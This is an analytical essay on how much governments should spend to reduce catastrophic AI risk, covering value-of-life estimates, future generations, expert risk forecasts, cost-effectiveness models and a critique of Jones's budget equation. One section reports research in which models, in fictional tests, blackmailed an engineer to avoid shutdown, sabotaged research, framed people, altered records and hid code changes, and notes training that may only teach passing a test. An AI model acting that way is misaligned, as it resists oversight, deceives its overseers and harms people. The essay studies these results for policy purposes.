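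A programme that is too expensive for one country could also be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. If the United States alone paid $1 trillion to cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, the cost would exceed the $646 billion that the reduction is worth to it.

### Can the VSL handle a danger that everyone shares?

The VSL is estimated from small individual risks, so multiplying it by a large risk soon gives sums that people don't have. At $14.1 million, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1.41 million to each person, which is more than most people own. Valuing everyone in the US at the full $14.1 million gives about $4.8 quadrillion, or around 160 years of national output. That total can't represent willingness to pay, because nobody could pay it.

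This objection largely doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's package, because the package changes each person's risk only slightly. If a statistical life is valued at $14.1 million, a cut of 0.055 percentage points is worth about $7,800 per American, or $780 a year for ten years. That is a lot for a poor household, but the country as a whole could afford it. The objection is much stronger against a programme that claims to remove several percentage points of risk.

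Survey evidence has a related weakness, because people often name similar sums for risk reductions of very different sizes. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk might pay only $150 to avoid a risk twice as large, which lowers the implied VSL from $10 million to $7.5 million. An analyst who extends such answers to a rare catastrophe can get very different figures depending on which question they start from.

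The VSL may also be too low for a shared catastrophe. Money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. In the standard model, ignoring bequests, the VSL equals V ÷ ((1 − p) × m), where V is the gain in wellbeing from living rather than dying, p is the baseline risk of death, and m is the wellbeing a living person gets from an extra dollar. A baseline risk of 1% raises the VSL by only about 1%, but a risk of 20% raises it by 25%. Someone who wants to leave money to their children has even more reason to spend it on prevention, because a global catastrophe may kill the children too.

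People may also care how they die and who dies with them. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, and Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics too. The loss of a whole society seems worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because nobody is left to carry on what the dead cared about.

However, adding all of this extra concern to the benefit would involve some double counting. If Anna would pay to protect Ben because she cares about his welfare in general, she should also mind the tax he pays for his own protection. An analyst who counts her concern for his safety but not for his costs will overstate the benefit.

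Who creates the risk may also matter. Willingness to pay assumes that people must pay to avoid a danger. If they have a right not to be exposed to a developer's experiments, the relevant sum is what they would demand to accept the risk, which their income doesn't limit. Some people would refuse a 10% chance of death at any price. A regulator deciding whether a company may impose a new risk has a good reason to ask how much people would demand, but a treasury dividing up tax money still has to use willingness to pay.

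The VSL also assumes that the economy carries on much as before, so that a dollar keeps roughly the same value, which would not be true in a catastrophe. Freeman and Groom discuss a similar problem with projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy, and recommend analysing social welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate. For AI, the VSL is a reasonable tool for valuing a programme that slightly reduces everyone's risk, but a poor one for putting a price on human extinction. It also doesn't cover a loss of human control in which most people survive, which Shulman and Thornley's count of deaths would miss entirely.

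### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure that works out to less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At that figure, a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that a physics experiment would destroy the world has an expected cost of $60 million a year, so even a small risk could justify substantial spending without placing an enormous value on the future.

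Jason Matheny gave future people far more weight in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). He considered a $20 billion asteroid defence that would halve a 1 in a million chance of extinction over a century. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, extinction would prevent 16 quadrillion life-years. Halving the risk would save an expected 8 billion life-years, at $2.50 each.

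Matheny's calculation shows why longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, favour spending on extinction risk. The argument requires that the future could contain a huge number of people, that their lives would be good, and that it is better for such people to exist than not. Many people reject the last premise. They think making people happy matters, but that nobody loses anything if a happy person is never born.

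Discounting can hide this disagreement. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death now counts as much as about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Much of that rate reflects the expectation that later people will be richer, which is a reason to value their money less but not their lives. The part that reflects pure impatience, 0.5% in Freeman and Groom's formula, would alone make one death now equal to about 12 deaths 500 years from now. They note that some economists would set this part to zero. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend dropping the standard rates and analysing social welfare directly.

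The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter but disputes how many there will be. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he points out that people who think extinction risk is high now often forget that it may stay high. If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries, because (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of one century. At a risk of 1% per century, the expected number rises from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. On this model, even complete safety for a hundred years is worth only about one extra century of human survival, which is a great deal but far less than Matheny's 1.6 million years.

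Thorstad adds in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that estimates of the future often assume very large populations, although birth rates could keep actual numbers much lower.

The main reply is that the risk may be unusually high now and fall later. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has entered a dangerous period that cannot last, because people will either bring the risks under control or succumb to them. If humanity survived this century and the risk then dropped to 0.001% per century, humanity could expect to last about another 100,000 centuries. Removing a 20% risk today would therefore add about 20,000 centuries in expectation. Someone who gave this scenario only a 10% chance would still expect a gain of about 2,000 centuries.

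Thorstad doubts that any proposed remedy, such as wiser institutions or settlements on other planets, would reduce the risk that much, that soon. The dispute is then about how much weight to give an optimistic scenario that nobody can test. Some longtermists think a small chance of a vast future should dominate the calculation. Critics see that as a reason to distrust the method, since a large enough imagined future could justify any sacrifice.

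Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think that governments should not act on it. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers not to develop technologies that pose only a slight danger, and voters would remove it from office. For the same reason, they object when longtermists value a programme by its effect on the distant future but judge it by cost limits meant for ordinary health care. They give Matheny's paper as an example.

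They also argue that little would be lost by stopping at ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best projects for saving living people are often the best for preventing extinction too, and returns fall quickly once those are funded. In their example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

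This argument is less certain to hold for AI, because it requires affordable measures, such as safety research, to deal with most of the risk. If substantially lowering the risk required slowing AI development and leaving people alive today much worse off, a government that counted future generations would do much more than one that didn't. Jones's estimates of the best budget also rise when future people are counted.

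Shulman and Thornley would still count future people, to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. The weight given to future people would then depend on the opinions of living citizens, which can shift. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that left a few survivors, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

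## Estimating how much risk the money removes

On cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's package pays for itself only if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.062 percentage points. Nobody can observe the actual reduction, so analysts have to estimate it from the baseline risk and how effectively the money reduces that risk. A high baseline doesn't justify a large budget on its own. Research isn't worth funding if it can't lower a 50% risk, but even a 1% risk can justify spending a great deal if there is a cheap way to halve it.

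### Expert estimates of the baseline risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The median describes the typical researcher's view, but the mean is the better guide to expected harm if every respondent is equally likely to be right.

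The wording also affected the answers. Another 661 researchers answered a narrower question about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. A further 655 were asked about the next 100 years, and their median was 5%, the same as with no deadline. Many people probably chose a round number to mean "unlikely but worrying". Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may worry more or less than the rest.

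Forecasting tournaments require more thought from participants. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting ordinary events, and had them spend months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

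The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The paper defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert forecast is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would use about 6%.

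Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and let them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the threshold for catastrophic harm was low, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The invented disaster, with $3 trillion of damage, would cause thirty times that loss.

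Some specialists give far higher figures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a worked example in 2026 with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that figure for an 18-month period in which developers work at full speed and AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

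| Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% median, 16.2% mean |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through loss of control | No deadline | 10% median, 19.4% mean |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% median |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% median |
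| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% median (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost, from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years | 21.5% mean |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Permanent loss of control | 18 months at full speed | 75% |

Risk estimates depend as much on who is asked as on which outcome they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the risk of extinction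 or near-extinction by 2100 at an average of 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

Most of these figures also probably take into account safety work that is likely to happen, whereas a budget needs an estimate of the risk without it. A researcher who expects a 20% risk without that work and 5% with it would probably answer 5%. Using 5% as the baseline would leave out three-quarters of the risk. Saeri and colleagues come closest to the estimate a budget needs, because their main scenario assumes that governments and companies add no new AI-specific protections.

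### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities of AI catastrophe as guesses, because forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory to justify them. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers have a tested theory that lets them work out the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that "experts felt it was about 5%" is a poor one.

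A good track record at other predictions doesn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet an observer would need around a hundred million forecasts to be confident which of the two is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

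They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists similar weaknesses in expert surveys, including that experts have no track record of predicting this kind of event.

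These criticisms mean that 5% shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but governments still need an estimate, because every budget implies one, even a budget of zero. A government that refuses to spend $10 billion on AI safety acts as if the money would reduce the risk by less than 0.0015 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley's break-even figure, and it should be able to defend that assumption. Even with the superforecasters' baseline risk of 0.38%, the programme would break even by removing about 1/250 of the risk.

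In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and distant events in policy. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

The two sides disagree less about safety spending than about restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restrictions, and they support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Some safety work meets that condition, such as protecting power grids from hackers, but research that is useful only against a rogue superintelligence does not. Anyone who wants to fund that research has to estimate the probability of that risk.

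Another commenter argues that the baseline is hard to define, and that better forecasts would not fix this. An analyst can imagine a world that does nothing about asteroids, but it is hard to imagine AI companies doing nothing about control, because customers want products that follow instructions. The baseline therefore depends on how much safety work developers would do for commercial reasons. Experts who assume different amounts can disagree about the baseline even if they agree about the danger.

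### Three ways to estimate effectiveness

One way to estimate the reduction in risk is to ask experts again. Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to imagine that governments and companies adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The panel still gave five of the 24 risks a probability above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities. The experts expected the mitigations to cut that risk from 21.5% to somewhere above 10%, or by roughly half at most. That would be an enormous benefit, but nobody estimated what the mitigations would cost, so we can't calculate the effect per dollar from these answers.

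The AI Futures Project judged that its 75% risk estimate would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan converts that judgement into a rate at which safety research removes risk, and uses it in a model of how developers should divide their compute. Gan notes that nobody has measured this rate.

An analyst can also estimate each step between spending and safer systems, then multiply the estimates. Money pays for researchers, researchers produce results, and developers who use the results build safer systems. This method makes the assumptions visible, but the errors multiply too. If each of four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be 81 times too high or too low.

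Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that means mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A budget based on expected harm still needs the mean, because a small chance of living in a very dangerous world adds a lot to the expected loss. But multiplying the mean baseline risk by the mean effectiveness of the spending is often wrong, because they can both depend on how hard AI safety is.

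| | Baseline risk | Share of it that the money removes | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | 1% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Safety is hard | 19% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Average of the two rows | 10% | 10.5% | 0.195 |

Multiplying the two averages in the bottom row gives 1.05 percentage points, more than five times the true figure of 0.195. The product is too high because the risk is highest where money helps least, a pattern that is plausible for AI. An analyst should first estimate the risk removed in each kind of world and then average the results.

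Analysts can also model how much safety investment a technology needs as it becomes more powerful. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt does this with "safety tax functions". The "tax" is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. He measures it as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment, and plots the ratio that developers need at each level of capability. If the curve never rises above 10%, a developer that always invests ten cents in safety for each dollar it invests in capability stays safe.

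How the necessary ratio changes over time depends on the kind of problem. Once builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could apply them to ever larger buildings at little extra cost, so the necessary ratio fell. Computer security needs continued investment because each new system gives attackers new openings. AI safety may combine the two, with spending needing to peak while researchers are still finding methods and then settle at a lower, permanent level. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak comes when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. If so, a fixed safety share that is generous today could be far too small for a few critical years.

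Since no amount of spending makes AI perfectly safe, he also draws a separate curve for each level of risk. The closer together the curves are, the more a given increase in spending lowers the risk. Nobody has the data to draw these curves for AI, so the method helps decision-makers think about when to spend but doesn't yet give a figure.

### What published models calculate

The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, commissioned one of the most detailed chains of estimates, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. It measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

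As a simple example, suppose a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, and that without the programme their research would have had no relevance to safety. The programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million. The full model then adjusts for ability, topic, productivity and the chance of leaving the field, and discounts research by 20% for each year it lies in the future.

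| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

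In the model, one scientist produces 84 research years in a single year, almost entirely because the scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as the average researcher and to work on a topic ten times as relevant. The adjustments for time, productivity and leaving the field have just as large an effect, reducing what the stipends produce from 18,000 research years per $1 million to 340. The discount rate changes the ranking of the programmes much less than it changes the totals, so the model is more useful for choosing between programmes than for setting a total budget.

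Only the first steps rest on much evidence. The charity knows roughly what its programmes cost and how many people took part. Most of the other inputs began as quick guesses, which staff and outside practitioners then adjusted. The analysts did not discuss the Atlas figures with its main organisers. Checking what former participants do now could improve the career estimates. A companion model, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), uses the same unit to evaluate a prize, a workshop and a social event for working researchers. Both models give their results in research years and do not estimate how much risk a research year removes.

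The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) built a calculator that also covers the last step. Its default settings for an AI project costing $8 billion to $20 billion include a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect, about a 1.9% chance that it helps, and about a 0.8% chance that it makes things worse. Safety research can do harm if, for example, it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up development. With these settings, the project lowers existential risk over the next century by about 0.6% overall.

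If that means 0.6% of a 5% baseline, the project removes 0.03 percentage points of risk, at a cost of $270 billion to $670 billion per percentage point. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans alone, so the project's benefits easily exceed its costs despite a 97.3% chance that it does nothing. With the superforecasters' baseline, the cost per percentage point rises to between $3.5 trillion and $8.8 trillion, which is close to break-even. The calculation is correct, but the 97.3% is a guess, and raising it to 99.7% would cut the benefit to about a ninth.

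### Better behaviour on a test

Some results in AI safety are precise measurements, but precision alone may not justify putting them straight into a chain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on misbehaviour that Anthropic's models had shown in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with a goal discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. Other scenarios gave the model an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

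Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. The researchers achieved a similar improvement with a set 28 times smaller, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma.

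Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did best in them. A developer that judged its safety spending only by the original test would have rated both methods nearly the same, and might have paid for the one that mostly taught the model to pass it.

Even the better method doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe falls. Suppose the baseline risk is 5% and the training removes 95% of the misbehaviour on the test. If every part of the risk fell in proportion, the training would reduce the risk by 4.75 percentage points. Suppose instead that this kind of misbehaviour accounts for a fifth of the risk, that a tenth of the improvement carries over to far more capable models, and that developers responsible for a fifth of the risk adopt the method. With those three fractions, none of which anyone has measured,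 the reduction is 4.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.019 percentage points, or 1/250 as much.

Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss, and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models improve. Anthropic has since described simulated settings in which frontier models altered records or hid a code change, after results on the blackmail test had improved. The experiment is still useful for deciding how to spend a safety budget, because it shows that one training method achieved the same result as another with far less data, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide how large the budget should be.

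### Why later dollars achieve less

Analysts often assume that each doubling of total spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. They commonly use 5%, though this is a guess. If the risk is now 5% and $5 billion has already been spent, the next doubling costs another $5 billion and lowers the risk to 4.75%. The doubling after that costs $10 billion and lowers it to about 4.5%.

| Total spent | Remaining risk | Cost per percentage point for the latest doubling |
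|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5.00% | – |
| $10 billion | 4.75% | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | 4.51% | $42 billion |
| $40 billion | 4.29% | $89 billion |
| $80 billion | 4.07% | $187 billion |

Spending sixteen times as much removes less than a fifth of the risk, and the last doubling costs more than nine times as much per percentage point as the first, though it may still be worth paying for. Jones has to make a similar assumption about effectiveness to calculate the best share of national output to spend. Gan also assumes diminishing returns to compute, so a developer that raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 100% learns only 2.74 times as fast.

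Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, for a broad class of cases where returns fall in this way, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on computer security, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to controls on AI agents. With a 1% baseline risk of the invented $3 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $30 billion, so the most society should spend is about $11 billion. But the rule doesn't cover projects that work only when complete. If a $20 billion project would remove the whole risk, but half the project would remove none of it, society should pay the $20 billion.

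Returns also fall because skilled people are scarce. Many leaders in the field consider talent a tighter limit than money. If a funder doubles its budget but can find only 25% more researchers, each one costs 60% more, and most of the extra money goes to higher salaries. New researchers also need training from experienced ones, who then have less time for their own work. A funder can ease the shortage by funding students now, but the benefit may arrive after the most dangerous period.

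AI systems that do safety research could loosen this limit. Compute would replace some of the staff time, and a safety team could grow as fast as it could buy chips, but people would still have to check the work. If checking takes a fifth of the time that a whole project takes today, then even instant, free AI research would make the team at most five times as productive. Checking may matter more in safety than in other fields, because the AI doing the research could have the same faults the team is looking for.

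The same tools speed up capability research, where progress is often easier to score automatically. If capability research becomes ten times as fast and safety research only five times as fast, each dollar buys more safety work, but safety still falls further behind. Developers would then need to devote a larger share of their spending to safety.

Better tools also affect when to spend. In the Center for AI Safety's model, research done next year is worth 20% less than research done this year, partly because early work shapes a young field. Someone who expects AI systems to be much better at research next year could reasonably value next year's research more and save some money for it. Waiting is risky if dangerous systems arrive at the same time as these better research tools, so a funder has a reason to build up test methods and staff before then.

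### Unlimited losses and tiny probabilities

Extreme outcomes can make an expected-loss calculation unusable. Suppose that a $1 trillion disaster has a probability of 1%, and that the probability halves each time the loss doubles. The $1 trillion disaster adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the $2 trillion disaster adds another $10 billion, and so on. If there is no largest possible loss, the total has no limit. If the probability instead fell to a third with each doubling, the total would be $30 billion. Nobody has enough data on disasters this large to know which pattern is right.

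The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. In his model, people have limited data, so very bad outcomes remain more likely than they would be under a bell curve. The value of an extra dollar also grows without limit as people get closer to having nothing. Together these assumptions make the expected benefit of protecting the future infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly everything it has for a little protection. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions about probabilities and people's preferences, and that people don't treat every small risk of extinction as infinitely bad.

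The simplest remedy is to cap the loss. An analysis that counts only living people has a natural cap, because the worst outcome is that they all die. For the United States, that cap is the $4.8 quadrillion calculated earlier. Weitzman recognised that a cap makes the answer finite, but that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. An analyst should try several caps. If the best budget grows tenfold whenever the cap does, the cap determines the budget, and the decision-maker should openly defend the cap they chose.

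It also helps to compare the world with the spending to the world without it. Money spent on a programme that leaves the worst outcomes just as likely is wasted, no matter how large the expected loss is. Slowing AI down could also lead to extreme outcomes, if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic.

Multiplying a vast but finite loss by a tiny probability causes a similar problem. Matheny estimates that extinction would prevent 16 quadrillion life-years, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it would be worth 16,000 life-years. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. No evidence could show whether a project's chance of success is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, or whether the project is more likely to do harm.

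One response is to trust a claim less when the evidence for it is weaker. If a funder has seen a thousand bold proposals and expects one of them to work as described, the funder should expect about a thousandth of the claimed benefit from a new proposal with no better evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* similarly warns that it is hard to be confident in any one estimate of what reducing existential risk is worth without much confidence in any one scenario for the future. The organisation has also examined alternatives to maximising expected value, including risk-averse rules. Under such a rule, a project that usually does nothing and sometimes backfires can rank below a dependable health programme even if the project's expected benefit is higher.

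Other people would ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. A funder who does this should apply the threshold to a whole programme of grants, or they will reject every grant in a programme they would have approved. Wearing a seat belt is sensible for a similar reason. A 10-mile car journey in the United States carries only about a one-in-ten-million risk of death, but people make thousands of journeys. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $50,000 safety grant pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about eight in 100 billion, which is below the threshold. But 200,000 such grants make up the $10 billion programme, which needs to reduce the risk by 1.5 in 100,000, well above the threshold.

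## Calculating the best share of national output

A government can calculate a budget from a money value for the harm and an estimate of how spending changes the risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known attempt in 2025. In his central case, the best budget is 15.8% of US output a year for ten years. That is about $4.9 trillion a year, or seven times what the largest cloud companies are investing in AI in 2026. The method is sound, but the 15.8% appears to rest on a mistake, because Jones's equation compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. When all ten years of cost are included, the same inputs give a best budget of zero. A large budget could be right only if the risk is higher, or spending reduces it more, than Jones assumed.

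### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones treats the whole country as one household with income y. It spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. Some years later comes a single moment of danger, when everyone dies with probability δ(x). The more the household has spent on safety, the lower that probability is. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, so the household can't escape the danger by doing without it. It chooses the x that makes this sum as large as possible:

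u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consuming now, and V is the wellbeing they get from the rest of their lives if they survive. The discount factor β lowers the weight of those later years. V covers only people alive today.

One more dollar for safety costs the household u′(c), the wellbeing it would have got from consuming that dollar. In return the risk falls by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. The household should keep spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

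u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives a more useful version, in which s is the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is how much a person's remaining years are worth, measured as a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones divides $10 million by US consumption per person, about $56,000, and gets roughly 180.

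For a rough answer, he uses a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, both of which he regards as low. The household would then spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of its income on safety. An effectiveness of 0.01 is low, since doubling the spending would reduce a 1% risk only to about 0.993%.

### Solving the central case

The rough answer treats effectiveness as fixed, although later dollars should achieve less. Jones therefore assumes a curve for the risk:

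δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−kx)

δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and k sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the central case, the baseline risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending one year's national output removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's output lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

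Jones puts the danger ten years away. A household that spends a share x of its income in each of those years spends 10x years' income in all, which makes k equal to 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. By then a 40-year-old who had 40 years to live has only 30, so he lowers the value of life from 180 to 135. Discounting at 1% a year brings it down to 122. He also assumes that an extra dollar matters four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. With income set at 1, the rule for the best budget becomes:

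e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, the return on the first dollar in Jones's accounting. The left side grows with x because later dollars remove less risk, and (1 − x)² on the right shrinks because giving up more consumption hurts more. At x = 0.158 the left side is 2.99 and the right side is 3.00, so the household spends about 15.8% of its income. That removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

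Jones also gives a quick approximation, which is the household's willingness to pay minus 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2. With a removable risk of 0.5% and a life worth about 120 years' consumption, willingness to pay is 0.6 years' income. The approximation therefore gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of output, which Jones says is too large for it to be valid. Returns fall too slowly in the approximation, and a household giving up 40% of its income is assumed to miss the last dollar no more than the first. At 40%, the left side of the full equation is 16 and the right side is only 1.5. The approximation is closer at half the baseline risk, where the budget is smaller. It gives 10% there, and the full equation gives 8.3%.

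### Ten years of benefit, one year of cost

The approximation also makes the mistake easier to see. The household is willing to pay a total of 0.6 years' income to eliminate the removable risk. But paying 40% of its income each year for ten years adds up to four years' income, and even 15.8% a year adds up to 1.58 years' income.

The dollar figures show the same problem. Output per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. The spending lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

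The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out k, but u(c) covers one year of lower consumption, because he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Charging for all ten years divides the right side of the equation by ten:

e^(6.93x) = 0.423 × (1 − x)²

No positive x solves this, because the left side is at least 1 and the right side is at most 0.423. The first dollar returns 42 cents and later ones return less, so the best budget is zero. Jones would have to value a life at $100 million to arrive at 15.8% again.

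Jones's opening estimate starts from the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, this is about 5% of income a year. The estimate doesn't account for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

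The rough answer needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is a share of a single year's consumption, so spread over ten years it comes to about $56 billion a year, or 0.18%. That is still several times the $2.7 billion to $9.8 billion estimated earlier for philanthropy and the compute of two leading developers.

The middle column of the next table gives the best shares Jones reports when he changes one input at a time. The last column gives the return on the first dollar when the cost includes every year of spending. A return below $1 means the best budget is zero.

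| Case | Jones's best share of output | First dollar's return at full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Four-fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
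| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% | $1.55 |

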